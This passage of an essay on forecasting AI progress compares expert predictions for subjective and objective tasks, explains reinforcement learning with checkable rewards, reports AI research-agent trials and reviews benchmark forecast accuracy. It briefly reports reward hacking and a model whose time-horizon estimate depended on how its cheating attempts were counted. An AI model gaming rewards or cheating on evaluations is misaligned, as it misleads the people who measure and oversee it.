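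Objective and subjective tasks differ more clearly in how well the experts ranked them. On average, the experts gave a probability of 51% to the objective tasks that AI achieved and 28% to those it did not. For subjective tasks, they gave a lower average probability to the four that AI achieved (about 16%) than to the other seven (23%). Four successes are too few to show that experts can't rank subjective tasks, but these forecasts would not have helped anyone predict which would come first.

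### Why the two groups might differ

One explanation, unrelated to judgement, is that many of the subjective tasks involve language, and language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. If this is the full explanation, objective tasks involving text or code should also have come early, and subjective tasks without text should not have.

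The next table separates the two factors and leaves out the two tasks decided by public reception. Its first two rows cover tasks that produce a written answer, translation, proof or program.

| Subject matter | Kind of task | Tasks | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | Subjective | 7 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Text and code | Objective | 5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Games and robots | Objective | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
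| Everything else | Subjective | 4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Everything else | Objective | 4 | 1.2 | 2 |

For text and code, the experts expected AI to achieve 1.4 subjective tasks and 1.4 objective ones, and it achieved three of each. Outside games and robotics, they expected it to achieve 2.6 objective tasks and it achieved five, so these came early by about as much as the subjective tasks did. The apparent difference between subjective and objective tasks in 2016 comes almost entirely from ten game and robotics tasks, of which AI had achieved only poker.

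This table has the same weaknesses as the first. The groups are small, and the pattern was visible before the tasks were sorted. But it fits the outcomes better. Again assuming independence, the shortfall in games and robotics is about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for the surplus in subjective tasks.

Much of the shortfall in games could be because labs lost interest in them, though that would not explain the lack of a laundry-folding robot. If this explanation is right, objective tasks would be late only where labs had stopped trying, and a lab that returned to one of the games might succeed quickly.

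Lenient judges could have produced the surplus in subjective tasks. A fluent answer impresses people, and an informal test by one person may miss its faults. If leniency were the main cause, the surplus should shrink under strict or blind judging, and objective tasks involving text should show no surplus. The first prediction has some support, since the ruling on explaining moves depended on a few casual games. However, the objective text tasks in the table also show a surplus, although the rulings on Python and on factual questions left the scorer some freedom too.

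The remaining explanation is that forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for subjective tasks. Someone forecasting a game can extrapolate from how fast programs have climbed the rankings, but nobody in 2016 had comparable data on the quality of history essays. Without it, people may guess a round number, and their forecasts should then include some that are far too early and others that are far too late, instead of being consistently too late.

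The survey answers offer some support for this. Seven of the 11 subjective tasks had a median 50% date exactly ten years away, compared with seven of the 19 objective ones. A difference of that size could easily be chance, but giving most of the subjective tasks nearly the same forecast would help explain why the experts ranked them so badly. The 2022 survey also offers some support. Among the five ChatGPT tasks, the median waits were five, nine and ten years for the three subjective ones and about four and five years for the two objective ones, so respondents were further off on the subjective tasks.

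Faster progress in language models and neglect of games together explain most of the pattern in the totals. The lack of a trend line is the most likely explanation for the poor ordering, and the only one of the four that would make subjective tasks harder to forecast in general.

### Why objective tasks may have moved ahead since 2024

More recent results suggest the opposite. AI probably reached the theorem and Putnam milestones decades before the 2016 panel's 50% dates. It reached the essay and pop song milestones roughly when the panel expected, and the bestseller milestone is still doubtful. Two related mathematical tasks are weak evidence by themselves, but a change in how developers train language models gives a reason to expect faster progress on objective tasks.

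Language models first learn by imitating text. Teaching a model to solve hard problems this way requires worked solutions, so the model has little to learn from where nobody can write them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, points out that checking an answer is often much easier than demonstrating how to reach it. Developers can then use a form of reinforcement learning, letting the model try its own methods and rewarding those that lead to correct answers.

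*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a model called R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows.

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each.
2. A program marked every attempt. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran the attempt against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for laying out its answer in the required format.
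3. The program compared each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.
4. It adjusted the model so that attempts with above-average rewards became more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, with limits on how far one step could change the model.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

*A* = (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

where *r* is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Suppose that four of the 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing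 from the question. The method therefore works best on questions that the model can answer some of the time.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human entrants. DeepSeek never showed it how to reason during this training. The model began to write longer solutions and check its work because those habits led to correct answers more often.

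A program can mark millions of attempts quickly and by the same standard every time. Grading 5.3 million history essays at five minutes each would take one teacher more than 200 working years. Developers therefore usually train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward.

Guo and colleagues warn that the longer a model trains against a reward model, the more likely it is to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. They say it is difficult to build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing. When they trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The judgements behind the helpfulness reward came from another DeepSeek model rather than directly from people. That model compared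 pairs of answers, and the team kept 66,000 pairs in which its judgements clearly favoured one answer.

R1's scores on math and on open-ended requests improved mostly at different stages of its training. During a stage that mainly rewarded correct reasoning, its score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 59% to 74%. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's, its score rose only from 50% to 56%. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it fell from 77% to 73%. The final stage, which included the preference rewards, barely changed the AIME score but raised AlpacaEval from 62% to 88% and Arena-Hard from 76% to 92%.

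The gain on Arena-Hard may overstate how much quality improved, because DeepSeek created its preference data using that test's prompt format. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at tasks that a program can check reliably, and think progress may be slower where no such check exists. If they are right, old forecasts based on how hard a task seems to people will be too late for many objective tasks and may be too early for some subjective ones.

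### How far the gains carry over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were strong at mathematics and found that most had not improved similarly in other areas. Progress on objective tasks such as mathematics may therefore not bring equal progress on subjective ones such as writing.

They then trained one base model on the same mathematics questions in different ways. One version imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, and another learned by reinforcement from the correct answers alone. The table shows average scores on groups of four tests.

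| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement on correct answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for the last row's score on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects, while imitation damaged performance on the non-reasoning tests. These tests include answering questions about a text, following exact instructions and spotting false statements, and Huan and colleagues scored all of them by accuracy. Their experiment shows that training on one objective task can help with others, but it doesn't test whether the model writes anything that people would enjoy reading.

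A newer experiment comes closer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately and kept the rest of the method as similar as possible.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
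| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on math problems with checkable answers made the model much better at conversation, but only about half as good as training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers did no better, scoring 30.3 on the same conversation test. A different AI judge gave every version much lower scores, but the conversation-trained model still scored well above the others.

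The model trained only on conversation did about as well at mathematics and coding as the one trained on mathematics, and was only slightly behind on the hardest contest problems. This is some evidence against the idea that checkable answers give mathematics a special advantage. But each model was trained for only 60 rounds, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. Short training can bring out abilities the base model already has, and it leaves little time for reward hacking to develop. A reliable check should help most in long training on hard problems, which the experiment did not include.

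Yin and colleagues used small models, and all the conversation scores came from AI judges. A good chat reply is also a smaller achievement than a novel or a hit song. Within those limits, the experiment suggests that training on objective tasks helps with subjective ones up to a point, after which further progress requires rewarding quality directly.

Researchers are trying to make such rewards more reliable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended training examples into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check the model's choice. Someone still has to judge which choice is right, though recognising a good paragraph is easier than writing one. Taste can also improve without a checkable reward. In the fiction experiment described earlier, trained writers preferred the AI's passages once it had been trained on an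 author's complete works.

### A test on open-ended research

Research involves both objective questions, such as whether an experiment runs, and subjective ones, such as whether the resulting paper is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same projects.

The two questions were the central questions of unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for analysing tables of data has become inaccurate because the data has changed. The answers were not online, so the AI could not look them up.

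For each question, an AI agent (a system that can use software and carry out long tasks) had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and credits to rent specialised computers. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers by the conference's standards.

The agents did all the research and engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People only fixed one software bug and dealt with some practical matters.

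The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the original researchers', but dropped them after small and poorly designed tests. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few warning signals, which failed, and concluded that no signal of that type could work. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

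The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own favoured answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team chose this design because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

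In a check using different software, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in many of the same ways on the data question. It used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. The team plans further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

#### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the main experiments, the team surveyed twelve coauthors, who knew how the agents would work but not the research questions. Their median probability that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%. Two gave 10% or less, five gave 20–30%, four gave 40–60%, and one gave 95%.

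They gave a median probability of 60% to a more moderate success, in which the agent would not produce an acceptable paper but would answer the question in a novel and defensible way, or otherwise impress the reviewer. It is hard to say whether this happened. The agents did not really answer either question, but the reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. The outcome depends on how much of the work has to impress the reviewer, so this forecast has the same problem as the one about the history essay.

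The coauthors predicted the subjective part of the work more accurately than the objective part. Seven of the twelve thought that if the agents failed, it would be because they lacked creativity or judgement, which is close to what the team found. Eleven coauthors also answered a question about possible problems. Nine of them expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but neither agent did. Seven expected selective reporting of results, but the team found no significant cheating of that kind.

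#### What two cases can show

Two rejections would not surprise someone who had given each paper a 30% chance of acceptance, since both would fail 49% of the time if the papers were independent. Both would fail 16% of the time for someone who had said 60%, but only once in 400 for someone who had said 95%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the most confident coauthor's forecast, but does little to show which of the other forecasts was better. Even if agents could succeed at 78% of such projects, they would fail both times in two attempts about 5% of the time.

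The two runs also shared a model, software and a research team, so they provide less evidence than two independent trials would. The reviews add more than the count alone, because neither paper came close to acceptance and both had similar faults. They are good evidence that this model, with this software, had trouble detecting when its research was inadequate, but they don't show how often agents would fail on other questions or how long the weakness will last.

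The comparison within each project is more useful for comparing subjective and objective tasks. In the same week, the same agent succeeded at work it could check by running a program and failed at work that required judgement. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts came from a different, unreleased model, and OpenAI may have left out many failed attempts, so comparing the manuscripts with these two rejections exaggerates the difference between the fields.

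How long any such difference lasts may depend on whether AI can learn to judge research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for training agents to do better research, as answer-checking programs do for mathematics. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it saw only bad papers, so its record doesn't show whether it can tell good papers from bad ones.

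## How forecasts of AI test scores have fared

Marking a test takes much less judgement than grading an essay or reviewing a conference paper. Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. A forecaster predicts the best score any system will have reached by a certain day, and the error is the difference between the predicted and actual scores. These forecasts give some idea of how much error remains when most of the subjectivity is removed. However, they usually cover only the next one to three years, so they should be more accurate than the AI Impacts task dates even if subjectivity made no difference.

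### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best AI scores on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part, though they could skip questions. AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of the respondents to AI Digest's survey said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. AI Impacts' respondents, who answered at about the same time, in December 2024, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, so AI Digest's respondents expected unusually fast progress.

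| Test | Type of problem | Best score when survey opened | Median forecast | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

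(On RE-Bench, the unimproved starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.)

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change during 2025 would have been off by about 40. The respondents therefore did well overall, and their median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right.

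The largest miss was on Cybench. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that many had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high. Together, the many models Epoch AI has run on that test have solved 87% of the problems, and a single model would have had to solve slightly more to match the median forecast.

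### Before and after o3

About three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of roughly 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was "around 30%" below the final result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it.

These figures must be percentage points. If the earlier group's median had been 30% below 40.7% in relative terms, it would have been about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's reported score, which they put at 24%, had already passed it. The earlier group's median was therefore about 11%, and the later group's was about 50%.

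The combined median was nearly perfect, but neither the group that answered before o3 nor the group that answered after it was close. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 of the forecasters, 138 from before o3 and 275 from after. Mixing low and high forecasts in roughly that proportion happened to give 40%. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, the median would have been about 30 points too low, and the same people would have looked like poor forecasters.

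o3's reported score came from OpenAI's own evaluation, and independent tests did not confirm it. The highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 18.7%. According to Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions. Even 18.7% was well above the earlier group's median for the end of 2025, so o3's result was still a surprise, though a smaller one than it first seemed. The final result of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's own testing, so anyone who started from OpenAI's figure started about five points too high.

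### Out-of-date starting figures

People often forecast a score by adding the rise they expect to the current score. If the current score is wrong, the forecast will be off even if they judge the rise correctly. At least four of the survey's questions had this problem, including one about the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Question | Starting figure | Better starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
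|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| SWE-bench Verified, after o3 | 71.7% | 62% | 88% (all respondents) | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 50% | 40.7% |

When Binksmith and colleagues wrote the Cybench question, they did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The revenue figure used OpenAI's income from August instead of December. o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified counted the best of five attempts at each problem, but the survey's rules allowed only one attempt.

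In all four cases the forecast missed in the same direction as the starting figure. On Cybench, adding the expected rise of 27 points to the corrected starting figure of 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Correcting the starting figure for revenue has a smaller effect. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4bn gives about $22bn, still far short of the actual $30.4bn. These corrections are rough because nobody knows which figure each respondent started from, but they suggest that some of the forecast error came from wrong information about the present.

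### A wrong median or too narrow a range

A median can miss by a lot without the forecaster having made a serious mistake. Someone who predicts 62% on Cybench but considers anything from 35% to 90% plausible has allowed for a result of 82%. If the same forecaster had been sure of being within five points, their range would have been wrong as well as their median.

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they estimated their uncertainty about right, roughly 80% of these ranges should contain it.

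| Question | Error of the median | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.03 too low | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 points too high | 87% |
| Cybench | 20 points too low | 70% |
| OSWorld | 13 points too low | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 1 point too low | 77% |
| Revenue | $14.4bn too low | 58% |

Across the five tests, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is almost exactly the intended share. (The OSWorld share probably refers to an earlier result of 66.3%, which AI Digest later raised.) The revenue ranges were clearly too narrow. Of the tests scored in percentages, FrontierMath had the most accurate median forecast, but nearly a quarter of its ranges missed the result. Fewer ranges missed for SWE-bench Verified, even though its median was less accurate. Five results are too few to establish that the group was well calibrated, because each result makes many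 of the forecasters right or wrong together.

In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI test scores for the end of June in each of the next four years. For 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of math contest problems, but the best score was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, writes that the results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, which means they had considered such high scores very unlikely. A limit in the software may have contributed, since one participant recalls that an earlier version of Hypermind restricted how wide a range people could enter.

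Two forecasts with almost the same median can differ in their ranges. In 2022 Steinhardt's median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%, and the median from AI experts in a separate tournament was 80%. He put a 5% chance on a score above 97.5%, while the experts put 5% on a score above 95%. A year later, forecasters on the platform Metaculus put a 7% chance on a score above 97.5% and 15% on one above 95%. By that later estimate, Steinhardt's upper limit was about right and the experts' was too low.

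Steinhardt had also registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the score on MATH and underestimated the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but both results fell well within his ranges. Sarma and colleagues describe him and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated in this exercise. Two results are too few to show calibration, though they do show that the forecasts avoided a large mistake both times.

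### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The tournament in that comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

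Four of the answers concerned AI capabilities. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
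| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many tests. Both groups' figures were well below that, and the superforecasters' were much lower. But as with the survey tasks, the four outcomes are not independent, because they all depended on better language models.

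The superforecasters' first answers also seem to have been based on outdated information. Steinhardt reports that they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. A model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, and he thinks they missed it. They raised their forecasts in the final round. The experts may have done better at first only because they already knew about Minerva.

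Across all 38 questions in the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred, and the experts were further off. For example, experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' higher expectations made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, so the AI results do not show that they had better judgement in general.

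The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Both rules did well because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, but assuming no change would have predicted AI scores in 2025 very poorly.

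### Forecasts already overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

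But the organisers of LiveCodeBench Pro keep changing the problems, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a very small set. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, it solved five of 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved only one, and together they had solved three different problems. Five correct answers out of 15 are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast of 14% still looks too low, but the size of the error is very uncertain, and GPT-5.2 may do worse on the next set. The question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless, because it counts the best score on any set.

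In April and May 2026, the panel answered a question about time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need much less time. The research organisation METR estimates these horizons from models' successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon because it requires a lower success rate.

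When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). With more than seven months left, this was already above the public's median and about 90% of the other two. Later models can raise the result but not lower it, because the question is about the longest horizon so far.

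The experts' median forecasts implied that growth in the time horizon would slow suddenly after 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave an 8-hour horizon an even chance of arriving by 2030, which would mean doubling only about once every three years after 2026. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert expected this slowdown. The superforecasters' date for the 8-hour horizon was 2028, which fits their short-term forecast better.

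### Whether the misses lean towards too slow

Most of the large errors so far have been underestimates. AI scored much higher than forecasters expected on MATH in 2022, on the tournament's tests, on Cybench and probably on LiveCodeBench Pro.

Progress has also fallen short of forecasts several times. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Overall, the group estimates that its numerical measures moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That estimate gives each category of prediction equal weight, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because nearly half of them concern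 computing power.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she also overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median for mid-2023 was 76.3%. The result was 69.6%, just below the crowd's middle 50%.

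These counterexamples come mostly from people who followed AI closely and had already seen earlier forecasts fail. Their forecasts missed in both directions, while the broader panels' forecasts were mostly too low. Following AI closely could explain the difference, but so could a tendency to expect fast progress. The AI Digest respondents expected much faster progress than AI researchers in general, and progress in 2025 may have happened to match their expectations.

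Two features of these questions also make low forecasts more conspicuous. First, new tests usually start with low scores, which leaves more room to underestimate than to overestimate. A forecast of 12.7% can be up to 87 points too low but at most 13 points too high. The reverse is true near the top of a test, and the clearest overestimates are on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high. Second, these questions share the early-scoring problem of the task surveys, because a forecast can be shown to be too low before its date but can't be shown to be too high until the date arrives. Both panel forecasts above are still open, so they should count for less than forecasts whose date has passed.

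Even with these allowances, the forecasts that missed tended to predict slower progress than occurred. The evidence for this is strong for forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, when several groups gave low probabilities to results that then occurred. It is much weaker for forecasts made since late 2024. Adding 20 points to the AI Digest medians (0.2 on RE-Bench) would have made them less accurate on three of the five tests.

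### Measured results also need rulings

Someone still has to decide which results count, and that decision can change whether a forecast was too high or too low. The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH also described a way of choosing among a model's answers that, according to Steinhardt, improved performance by about 10%. The improvement did not count because the researchers had used forbidden training data. If it had counted, the result would have been above the Metaculus crowd's median instead of below it.

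In another paper, released soon after that forecast closed, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of the post disagreed about whether such a result should count for later forecasts. One pointed out that the question text did not forbid it. Another replied that a comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, since a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possibilities.

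The AI Digest survey had similar problems:

- On OSWorld, AI Digest first recorded 66.3% and later 72.6%. College students had scored 72.4%, so the change decides whether AI had matched them. The test itself had also changed. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them use live data from the web.
- On RE-Bench, the final result covers only five of the seven problems. It belongs to Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.
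- One question was whether OpenAI would rate a model as a "High" risk for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. The next month Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule the question ambiguous, but the final ruling was yes. The median forecast had been 30%, so this ruling gives it a squared error of 0.49, where the earlier one would have left it without a score.

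The forecast can be unclear as well as the result. The AI Futures Project compared the growth of time horizons with two versions of its own prediction. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace its model predicted, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error. Progress therefore looks on schedule whenScored against the model but slow when scored against the graph.

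These choices matter more as AI systems improve. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on whether it counted attempts in which the model had cheated as failures, excluded them or counted them as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a bigger gap than most forecasters' ranges would cover. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well short of that if cheating counts as failure, and far past it on the other two counts. Cotra also expected METR to need new tasks before it could measure even 24 hours accurately.

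The software around a model can have a large effect on its score too. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the same day, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. If a forecast of "at least 90% by the end of 2026" didn't specify the software, it would be unclear whether the forecast had already come true.

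A scorer can at least state these choices exactly and apply them the same way to every model, which is harder when judging the quality of an essay.

### From scores to useful work

People usually care about AI test scores because they want to know when AI will be able to do some kind of work. A score forecast can tell them that only if they also know which score the work requires. A forecaster who misjudges the required score can predict test scores correctly and still be years off about when AI will be able to do the work.

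This step is difficult because the tests differ from ordinary work. RE-Bench is meant to measure research skill, but Epoch AI describes its problems as "clean", with quick feedback and little to do in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2024 came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and letting an automatic scorer pick the best. A researcher with a new problem has no such scorer, so they may not be able to tell which of 128 attempts to use.

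There is some direct evidence that AI systems can score well on coding tests without making programmers faster. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers working on open-source software took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, AI Futures Project reports. The best systems of that period were already solving more than 60% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. Someone who had forecast those scores perfectly, and assumed that programmers would therefore work faster, would have been wrong about this group. The tools have improved since, and when Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding output. That figure relies on people's own impressions, which the trial gives reason to treat with caution.

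The AI Digest respondents were about right on test scores but expected barely half of the revenue that the three companies reached. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but companies and individuals seldom keep paying for something that doesn't help them. If the respondents had used their score forecasts to date the spread of AI into paid work, they would have chosen too late a date.

Accuracy in forecasting scores is also weak evidence of who is right on larger questions, such as when HLMI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the five tests, and that the later group's small advantage could easily be chance. Some forecasters expect test scores to rise quickly but HLMI to take decades, because they doubt that the tests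 measure much of what human workers do. Another year of accurate score forecasts would not show whether they are wrong about HLMI.

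## Writing questions about subjective tasks that can be settled

Scorers of the essay, song and novel milestones had to decide what the questions meant after seeing what AI had done. A question writer can make most of those decisions in advance. Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to find what a question leaves undecided. They imagine someone who knows every fact about the future but can't read the question writer's mind. The question passes if this person could answer it without asking what any of it means.

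"Will a two-legged robot finish the 2030 Boston Marathon?" nearly passes the clairvoyant test, though the clairvoyant might ask whether the robot may change its battery during the race. "Will AI write a good essay by 2030?" fails because a clairvoyant who knew every essay AI systems will write by then, along with every grade and every reader's opinion, would still have to ask whose opinion decides whether an essay is good.

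AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" also fails the clairvoyant test, even for objective tasks, because it depends on what a lab could have done if it had tried, and the clairvoyant knows only what labs will do.

Question writers can also miss ambiguities in their own wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of lesson time US school pupils would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had to leave the question out of their analysis in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* because panellists read it in opposing ways. Asking a few people to settle the questions using invented outcomes before a survey starts would catch some of these problems.

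### A blind test with fixed rules

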